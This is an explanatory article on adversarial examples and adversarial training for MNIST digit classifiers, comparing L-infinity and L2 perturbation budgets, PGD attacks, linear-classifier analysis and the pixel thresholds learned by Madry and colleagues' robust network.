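# Adversarial training under L-infinity and L2 norms, and what adversarial examples look like on MNIST

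## Background: MNIST digits, perturbation norms and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration, called the perturbation, is usually small. For example, a person still sees a 3 in the altered image, but a network that classified the original correctly now classifies the altered version as an 8. Adversarial training is a standard remedy in which the network is trained on the worst altered versions of its training images that an attack can find. Finding the worst version requires a limit on the perturbation's size. The two most common measures of size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

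The choice of norm affects what a network learns and which changes still fool it. It also bears on whether robust networks fail in ways people can understand, as many researchers have hoped. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, wrote that even for handwritten digits, no network existed whose adversarial perturbations were large and would "make semantic sense to humans". On a digit, such a perturbation would add, remove or join strokes.

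### The digits and the classifier

MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers drew them from a larger collection by the US standards agency NIST, with samples from Census Bureau employees and high school students. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the processing steps in *Cold Case*. The original images were pure black and white, 128 pixels on a side. MNIST's makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed it in a frame of 28 by 28 with its centre of gravity in the middle. A rounding error puts the centre half a pixel off, on average. The shrinking produced the greys, because a pixel that straddles the edge of a stroke gets a value between black and white.

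Each image is a list of 784 numbers, from 0 for the black background to 1 for white ink, and most of them are at or near 0 or 1. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6%, about 47 pixels, lie between 0.2 and 0.8. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) has similar figures, with about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) turned every pixel black or white, with 0.5 as the cutoff, and the digits looked almost the same.

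A classifier for this task takes in the 784 numbers and returns ten, one per digit. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes ten raw scores, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which can be read as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

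Training tries to reduce the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct digit is $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. It is near zero when this probability is near one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The backpropagation algorithm computes how a small change to each weight would change the loss, and training then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

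The same calculation works on pixels. Differentiating the loss with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, which has 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Brightening a pixel whose gradient is positive, or darkening one whose gradient is negative, would raise the loss. The input gradient has the shape of an image, so it can be displayed as one. Most attacks start from it.

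### Measuring a perturbation

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. Its $p$-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{784} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it is the square root of the sum of their squares. As $p$ grows, the largest change increasingly determines the norm, and the L-infinity norm is that largest change. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels that changed. A few examples on a 28 by 28 image show how differently these measures rank the same changes.

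| Change to the image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty pixels go from black to white | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| A solid vertical bar, 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel sideways | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

The budget $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the definition that most of the field uses. An altered image is an adversarial example if the classifier labels the original correctly but gives the altered version a different label, and the distance between the two images is at most $\epsilon$. In a targeted attack, the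 attacker tries to get a particular wrong digit, while in an untargeted attack any wrong digit is enough.

An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is too large to be useful. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the scale, so an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a sanity check. It gives another for L2, which is that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. It also notes that people can often still identify the digit at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

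Robustness can be measured in two ways. One fixes the budget $\epsilon$ and reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. The other sets no budget and reports the mean or median size, over many images, of the minimal perturbation, which is the smallest change that alters the network's classification. Both scores depend on the attack, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples and makes the network look more robust than it is.

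### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum corresponds to an attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most raises the loss for one image and the current weights. The outer minimum corresponds to training the network on the images the attack produces. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network. Much of the formula's appeal is that this is a stronger aim than resisting a particular attack.

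Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in general form repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, d(g_t)\big), \qquad g_t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y).$$

The attack starts by adding random noise to the digit, within the budget. It then computes the input gradient $g_t$ at that point. The function $d$ turns the gradient into a step direction that suits the norm (for L-infinity, it keeps only the sign of each entry), and $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. If the step makes the perturbation too large, the projection $\Pi_S$ moves it to the nearest point inside the budget. Under L-infinity with a budget of 0.3, the projection cuts any pixel change larger than 0.3 back to 0.3. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack then computes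 a new gradient at the new point and steps again. Mądry and colleagues took forty steps of 0.01 on MNIST, more than enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget.

When the loop ends, the altered image replaces the original in the training batch, still with the label 3, and the weights are updated once as usual. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With forty steps, training takes roughly forty times as much computation as usual.

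The worst perturbation changes with the weights, so updating the weights on the attacked images might not lower the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues justify the practice with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. If the loss is smooth, the gradient computed with the worst perturbation held fixed gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Training real networks does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds a local maximum, which may be lower than the global one.

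The gap between the loss that PGD finds and the true maximum matters more than the kinks, because training can reduce the loss PGD finds without reducing the maximum. For instance, training can make the input gradient useless as a guide while adversarial examples remain nearby. This is called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing for it with attacks that do not use gradients, including decision-based attacks, which use only the classifier's predicted labels.

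### What the budget was meant to stand for

The formula doesn't mention people, but the choice of $S$ was meant to take human perception into account. Mądry and colleagues write that they choose $S$ for images so that it "captures perceptual similarity". Xu and colleagues describe the distance and its threshold as a model of how close an altered image must be to the original to fool a human observer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) describe the limit as a way to preserve the image's meaning. These aims overlap but differ. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish an attacker whose changes must be undetectable from one who may make any change that preserves the content. For digits, it is useful to split the matter further,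 into three questions.

A change to an image is visible if a person can detect it, even if they still read the same digit. For example, a grey haze over the black background of a 3 is easy to see, but it doesn't look like part of any digit, and anyone would still call the image a 3.

From here on, we call a perturbation perceptually meaningful if people see it as moving the digit towards another class by adding, removing or joining strokes, even if they still read the original digit. For example, faint bars across the two gaps on the left of a 3 are perceptually meaningful because they resemble the strokes that an 8 has and a 3 lacks, although most people will still read a 3 while the bars are faint.

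Altering an image can change its human label, which is the digit that most people say it shows. Tramèr and colleagues treat the human label as the altered image's true label, and allow one further label for images that show no digit, such as a flat grey square. In an example they print, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

A change to an image must be visible to alter the label people give it, but a visible change may be only noise, and a meaningful change may leave the label the same. An experiment that tests for one of these properties is easily mistaken for a test of another. Sharif and colleagues, for example, thought it unclear what one would learn by asking people how similar two images are, so they showed the originals and the altered versions to separate groups and asked each group which digit it saw. Different answers from the two groups show that the change is visible, but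 matching answers don't show that it is invisible, since people give a smudged 3 and a clean 3 the same label.

Norms are a poor guide to all three. Changing twenty pixels from black to white can redraw a 3 as a 5, yet this change has an L2 norm of 4.5, smaller than that of a haze of 0.3 over the whole image. Gilmer and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure: people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, but for most images the change is large in any norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see while changing the image only slightly in norm. On visibility alone, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which no pixel norm matched people's judgements of a just-noticeable difference.

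The third question matters most for adversarial training, because the min-max formula keeps the original label $y$ for every perturbation in $S$. If the budget is large enough to turn one digit into another, training pushes the network towards the original label on an image that people now read as a different digit.

### Why MNIST, and its limits as a test

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, as of 2020, it was the only image dataset on which anyone could train networks to resist norm-bounded perturbations of substantial size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, and changes that small can hardly add or erase a stroke. A budget ten times larger allows perturbations that partly add or erase one, so it makes sense to ask whether adversarial examples do this. Digits also suit the question because they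 are centred and scaled alike, so the difference between two overlaid digits is a set of strokes that a person can name.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, but call it typically a poor choice for studying adversarial examples because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes mostly lie far apart. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, an attack cannot push a fully black or fully white pixel across the midpoint, so a network can remove most of the perturbation by rounding its input, without learning anything about the shapes of digits. Rounding does not provide the same defence on photographs. For this reason, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* warns that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks.

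*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tests three network designs and finds that those trained on MNIST are more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10 in nearly every comparison, which suggests that robustness depends partly on the data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that shifting the data without changing its meaning can greatly change how robust a model is after adversarial training on the shifted images.

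Results may also depend on which test digits a study uses. Yadav and Bottou found that the first 5,001 test images come from high school students and the other 4,999 from 48 Census Bureau employees, whose comparatively clean writing causes few errors. Some attacks are so slow that researchers run them on only a hundred or so images. Xu and colleagues, for example, used the first hundred that their network classified correctly. A sample taken this way from the front of the test set contains the students' handwriting, so the results may look worse than they would on the whole set.

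## How the norm shapes a perturbation

Every step of PGD starts from the input gradient, but the norm determines how the attack uses that gradient to change the pixels. L-infinity and L2 attacks on the same network and digit can produce perturbations that look unrelated.

### The best single step

A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g$ is the input gradient. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as the budget allows.

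Under L-infinity the limit applies to each pixel separately, so spending on one pixel takes nothing away from another. The best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 as far as a pixel with a gradient of 1. One step of size 0.25 made an ordinarily trained network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST test images.

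Under L2 the pixels share a single budget. Moving a pixel by $t$ raises the loss by $|g_i|t$ but uses up $t^2$ of the squared budget, so each further bit of movement costs more than the last. The attacker does best when the last bit of budget earns the same on every pixel, which happens when $t$ is proportional to $|g_i|$:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2.$$

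Under an L2 constraint, a pixel with ten times the gradient of another changes ten times as much and uses a hundred times as much of the squared budget. Most of the change is therefore in the pixels to which the loss is most sensitive.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both steps from one formula. For a budget in the $p$-norm, the best step is

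$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

With $p=2$, the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient itself. As $p$ grows, the exponent shrinks to 0, and the step depends only on the sign of each gradient component. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the perturbation concentrates on the pixel with the largest gradient. In every case the loss rises by about $\epsilon\|g\|_q$, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. L1 is the dual of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual.

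The difference between the steps is easiest to see on a linear classifier, because its input gradient is a multiple of its weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after a sign step of 0.25. They displayed the signs of the weights as an image and judged it "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin (2016) disagreed in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They found that the weight vector points nearly along the line from the average image of one digit to the average image of the other, so the perturbation is meaningful.

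Part of the disagreement comes from the norm. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, revisited the 3s and 7s and pointed out that the sign step has a noisy border, three to five pixels wide. Hardly any digit has ink there, and the weights are close to zero but not exactly zero, so the sign function turns them into full-size changes. The L2 step barely changes the border and mostly alters the pixels where 3s and 7s have their strokes. When Galloway and colleagues scaled up the true gradient and clipped it at 0.25 per pixel, they got almost the same error rate as with the sign step (58.9% against 59.1%) with less L2 distortion (4.00% against 4.57%). In the altered images, a faint average 3 is visible in the 7s, and a faint average 7 in the 3s.

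That picture is less surprising than it looks, because they had set the classifier's starting weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. But they report that training from scratch produces roughly the same weights, provided it includes L2 weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. According to the geometric explanation in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, the penalty controls how far the boundary between two classes can tilt towards the data.

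### What a budget buys

Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, much larger than the L2 budgets used on MNIST. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 or an L2 budget of 1.5, and raised the L2 budget to 4 when they wanted visible changes. Within an L2 budget, an attacker can distribute the change across pixels in very different ways.

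| L2 budget | Equal change to all 784 pixels | Pixels it can change by 0.3 | Pixels it can flip from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 177 | 16 |
| 8.4 | 0.30 | 784 | 70 |

An L2 budget of 1.5 allows two complete pixel flips, because two flips have an L2 norm of 1.41 and three have a norm of 1.73. The same budget would instead allow a grey line 25 pixels long at a brightness of 0.3. A budget of 4 allows sixteen flips, slightly fewer than the twenty that turned a 3 into a 5 in the example from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues.

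Neither of the two training budgets contains the other. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by 0.3, which produces a perturbation with an L2 norm more than five times the L2 budget of 1.5. But it doesn't allow even one pixel to flip between black and white, which the L2 budget does. Robust accuracy under the L-infinity budget and under the L2 budget therefore measure resistance to different perturbations, and neither is the harder test in general.

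Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which greatly restricts perturbations on MNIST. A black pixel can only get brighter, so changing it helps the attacker only if its gradient is positive. If positive and negative gradients are about equally common on the background, the attacker can't use half of the background pixels. Similarly, a white pixel can only get darker, so its gradient must be negative. If half of all pixels are blocked, the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every other pixel by 0.3 is about 5.9, down from 8.4 with no pixels blocked.

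Blocked pixels reduce an attack's gain more under L-infinity than under L2. If an L-infinity attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3, a blocked pixel's unused allowance cannot go to other pixels, so blocking half of the total absolute gradient halves the gain. An L2 attacker can change the remaining pixels more to compensate. If half of the squared gradient lies on blocked pixels, the attacker can still achieve $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of the original gain. An attack that takes many steps and respects the pixel limits can redistribute the change this way, but a single L2 step followed by clipping does not.

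The limit also affects how perturbations look. On a nearly black and white image, almost every change either adds ink to the background or removes ink from a stroke. A sign step does both across the whole image, so people see grey speckle around a paler digit.

### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum of adversarial training has an exact solution. Let $y$ be $+1$ for one digit and $-1$ for the other, and let the classifier answer according to the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the loss falls as the margin rises. The attacker therefore wants the smallest possible margin. By the same reasoning as for the gradient, a perturbation within the budget can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. Adversarial training then amounts to

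$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\|w\|_q - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big),$$

with $q=1$ against L-infinity attacks, the case that Goodfellow and colleagues worked out, and $q=2$ against L2 attacks. One step finds the worst perturbation, and forty steps would find nothing worse. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so on real digits it somewhat overstates the damage.

For a linear classifier with four input pixels and weights $w=(3,1,1,1)$, an L-infinity attack of size $\epsilon$ moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ and lowers the margin by $3\epsilon+\epsilon+\epsilon+\epsilon=6\epsilon$. The first pixel accounts for half of that reduction. An L2 attack of the same size moves the pixels by $0.87\epsilon$, $0.29\epsilon$, $0.29\epsilon$ and $0.29\epsilon$, and lowers the margin by $\sqrt{12}\,\epsilon$, or about $3.46\epsilon$. The first pixel accounts for three quarters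 of that reduction.

Whether the weak pixels are worth keeping depends on how much they help on clean images. Suppose that the four pixels, multiplied by $y$, average 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that $b$ is zero, and that the budget is 0.2 in either norm. The average margins are then as follows.

| Weights | Clean images | Worst case, L-infinity | Worst case, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.51 |
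| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Dropping the weak pixels reduces the clean margin by a quarter under either norm. The classifier still becomes more robust to the L-infinity attack, because that attack could use those pixels to reduce the margin by more than they added to it. It becomes less robust to the L2 attack.

The L1 penalty increases by $\epsilon$ for each unit of weight, whichever pixel it is on and however small the weight already is. If a pixel contributes less than $\epsilon$ per unit of weight, its best weight is zero. Under the L2 penalty, adding a little weight to pixel $i$ increases the penalty at a rate of $\epsilon w_i/\|w\|_2$, which is close to zero while $w_i$ is small. The classifier therefore gains by spreading its weights over every pixel that carries any information. The resulting weights look like a template of the difference between the two digits.

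Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved a precise version for an idealised case where the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Against L2 attacks, the best classifier of any kind is linear and uses the whole template $\mu$, shrunk by the factor $1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|_2$. Shrinking keeps the template's proportions, so when both classes are equally common, the best robust classifier is identical to the best ordinary one. Against L-infinity attacks, the best linear classifier uses $\mu$ with each entry moved $\epsilon$ closer to zero, and entries smaller than $\epsilon$ in size set to zero. In the four-pixel example, a budget of 0.2 leaves $(0.1,0,0,0)$ under L-infinity, while under L2 the proportions stay at 3 to 1 to 1 to 1.

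Real pixels are neither Gaussian nor independent of each other. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) keeps the Gaussian assumption but allows correlated features, and proves that the best robust linear classifier in that case is unique up to scale when the perturbation budget is not too large.

The difference between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. If $n$ weights all have size $m$, an L-infinity attack shifts the score by $\epsilon mn$ and an L2 attack shifts it by $\epsilon m\sqrt n$. Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial dataset around this fact. One strong feature equals $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. Many weak features each have an average slightly on the label's side of zero, with much larger noise. With 900 weak features that average 0.1 in the label's direction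 and have noise of standard deviation 1, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move each average to 0.1 in the opposite direction, which makes the sign of the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. A budget below 1 cannot change the sign of the strong feature.

The order reverses in L2. A typical example lies 3 units (0.1 × 30) from the boundary of the classifier that sums the weak features, but only 1 unit from the boundary of the one that uses the strong feature. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) concluded more generally from the same kind of data, with L1 in place of L2, that a feature is robust only to a particular kind of perturbation.

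The dual norm in the formula resembles ordinary weight decay, but it acts inside the loss. Once an image's worst-case margin is well above zero, its loss is near zero and the penalty hardly matters. Weight decay is a separate term added to the loss, and it shrinks the weights however large the margins are. In Galloway and colleagues' geometric description, adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss, while weight decay rescales the loss. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training of their networks with $\epsilon=0.25$, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training set.

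### The weights of a 5-versus-7 classifier

Tsipras and colleagues checked the L-infinity prediction on real digits. They trained a linear classifier with 784 weights to tell 5s from 7s, once normally and once against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.2. For each pixel, they compared the learned weight with the pixel's usefulness, the absolute value of the average of $y x_i$. When the two digits are equally common, this is half the difference in average brightness between them. The calculation above suggests that the robust classifier should ignore pixels with a usefulness below 0.2, those whose average brightness differs by less than 0.4 between a 5 and a 7.

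The plots of the weights show that the ordinary classifier gives weight even to pixels barely related to the label. Some of that weight probably comes from chance, since even a useless pixel will correlate slightly with the label in a finite training set. The robust classifier puts its weight on a small number of strongly related pixels and none on pixels whose correlation with the label is below a certain threshold.

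| Training | Clean accuracy (training / test) | Accuracy under attack (training / test) | L1 norm of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% / 92.10% | 13.69% / 14.95% | 41.08 |
| Adversarial | 94.05% / 70.05% | 76.05% / 74.65% | 13.69 |

An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift the ordinary classifier's score by up to 8.2 and the robust classifier's score by up to 2.7, according to the dual-norm formula. This fits the large difference in accuracy under attack, but the published numbers should be read with caution. In the published table, the robust classifier's test accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images. At least one of those two figures must be wrong, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The number 13.69 also appears both as an accuracy and as a norm, perhaps because of a copying error. The robust classifier's training accuracies are consistent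 with each other, and the finding about which pixels carry weight does not depend on the table.

To separate the effect of pixel choice from that of the training method, Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels by usefulness and trained ordinary classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones, with no attack during training. As they added more of the weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With only a few strong pixels, the ordinary classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. So most of the benefit of adversarial training in this task seems to come from discarding weak pixels, and discarding them by hand achieves it with less computation.

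The experiment did not include a classifier trained against L2 attacks. The nearest evidence for the spread-out template is the weight decay result of Galloway and colleagues, whose penalty also depends on the L2 norm of the weights and also produces a template that is roughly the difference between the average digits. The experiment's results also do not carry over directly to deep networks because, unlike a linear classifier, deep networks can apply a threshold to each pixel's brightness before they compare shapes.

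### Magnified perturbations of an ordinary network

A template of the difference between two digits is a picture of strokes to add and remove, so an L2 step against a linear classifier changes a digit in a way people can partly read. Early evidence suggests that something similar can happen in a network with hidden layers, even without adversarial training. Lyu and colleagues applied a single L2 step of length 1 against an ordinary network with sigmoid units to ten sample digits, one of each class. The altered digits looked the same as the originals. When the researchers made the same perturbations ten times as large, the 2 lost its bottom right corner and moved towards a 7. The 3 gained strokes that extended it towards an 8, and the 6 lost one part and grew another, which made it resemble a 5.

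The structure of the gradient offers an explanation. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten logits:

$$g = \sum_{k}(p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for digit $k$, $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to it, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Only the correct digit has a negative coefficient. The step therefore removes whatever raises the correct logit and adds whatever raises the others, in proportion to their probabilities. If a single rival holds most of the remaining probability, the step erases parts of one digit and draws parts of another. If the remainder is spread over many digits, the step mixes several pictures into a blur.

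Lyu and colleagues applied this reasoning to the other seven digits. They attributed the fuzziness of the 4, 5, 7 and 8 to low confidence, and the clarity of the 0, 1 and 9 to confident predictions that make the coefficients small. The second explanation is doubtful because the L2 step divides the gradient by its own length, so a gradient that is small overall yields a perturbation as large as any other. Digits can still differ in how the remaining probability divides among the rivals, and in whether the gradients of the logits look like strokes.

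A length of 10 also exceeds the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label, so a perturbation that long could replace many digits with a real example of another class. It goes far beyond the region where the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide to the loss. The pictures show the direction of the first step, but they do not show that the network's smallest adversarial examples would look like other digits to anyone. Lyu and colleagues judged the ten images themselves, and only three moved recognisably towards a particular digit. They also did not show sign steps on the same images, which would have separated the effect of the norm from the effect of the network.

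The perturbations made little sense to the eye even when Lyu and colleagues magnified them and displayed them without the digit underneath. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that the input gradients of ordinary networks were noisy and had no coherent pattern, on both MNIST and photographs, unlike those of adversarially trained networks. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a geometric reason. Natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and in their account ordinary training makes the network's output change fastest at right angles to that surface. A direction towards a real image of another class runs roughly along the surface. A typical direction at right angles to it has a small positive or negative entry in nearly every pixel. For a vector of length 1 over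 $n$ pixels, these entries are of the order of $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.04 on MNIST. Such a direction looks like random speckle, especially after an L-infinity attack has raised every entry to the same size.

If the gradient contains some strokes and a lot of speckle, the L-infinity sign step changes a speckled background pixel as much as a pixel in the gap of a 3. Most of the image is background, so speckle dominates the perturbation. The L2 step keeps the gradient's proportions, so strokes stand out if the gradient is strongest there, but it cannot produce strokes that the gradient lacks.

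## What L-infinity training learns: pixel thresholds

On MNIST, an L-infinity attack can put most of its change into the black background. A network can make that change harmless by treating every pixel below a brightness threshold as black. The best-known robust network for MNIST, which Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, learned to do this without anyone building it in. Its thresholds explain much of the results of later attacks.

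### Accuracy under attack

The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block. A layer of 1,024 units then combines the results.

After ordinary training, this network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but a single sign step reduced that to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues then trained it against forty-step PGD with a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under attacks within that budget depended on how thoroughly the attack searched.

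| Attack, L-infinity budget 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One sign step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 random start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 random start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 random starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

To see whether still more starts would help, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and later results for this budget mostly agree. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives 88.79% as the lowest accuracy that any attack with access to the weights had achieved by then. Without the weights, the best entry on an early leaderboard of the public *mnist challenge* contest (2017) lowered the network's accuracy only to 92.76%.

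Accuracy falls sharply when the perturbation limit rises just above 0.3. At a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey, an iterative sign attack by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reduced accuracy to zero.

Training with a larger budget did not raise the limit. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy under attack was 95.5% at 0.1, 92.7% at 0.2 and 91.1% at 0.3. At 0.4, accuracy was 11.35% on both attacked and clean images. Since 11.35% of the MNIST test digits are 1s, the network was almost certainly classifying every image as a 1. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same kind of collapse at 0.3 when the network was too small.

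Sharma and Chen find the failure understandable because changes of 0.4 are plainly visible, but visible changes don't necessarily prevent correct classification. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel stays at or below 0.4 and a white one at or above 0.6, so a cutoff at 0.5 still separates them. The collapse looks more like a failure of the training procedure than a limit on what the network can represent. Increasing the budget during training might have helped. Tramèr and Boneh used a third of the budget in the first pass through the data to speed up training at 0.3.

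### Three filters with one weight each

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of an ordinarily trained network and two adversarially trained ones, which differed only in their random starting weights. In both robust networks, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight cannot compare neighbouring pixels, so it cannot detect an edge or a curve. It only multiplies each pixel by a constant. The network then adds a bias and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

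$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta).$$

The output is zero for every pixel with brightness below the threshold $\beta/\alpha$. Tramèr and Boneh read the values off one of the released networks. Two filters have a threshold of 0.3, with slopes $\alpha$ of about 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of 0.7 and a slope of about 0.86.

| Pixel | Brightness | Slope 0.6, threshold 0.3 | Slope 1.34, threshold 0.3 | Slope 0.86, threshold 0.7 |
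|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, raised by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |
| White, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| White, unchanged | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

An attacker with a budget of 0.3 could brighten the whole black background without changing the output of any of the three filters. A black pixel raised to 0.6 crosses the lower threshold and produces three quarters of the response of a white pixel darkened to 0.7 by an attack. Adversarial training teaches the network to treat strokes at 0.7 as ink, so it probably treats a background pixel at 0.6 as close to ink.

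White pixels have less protection. Darkening one by 0.3 removes 43% of the response of the two lower filters and all of the response of the third. So an attacker can still weaken strokes and alter the grey pixels at their edges within the budget, and these changes presumably cause the remaining errors.

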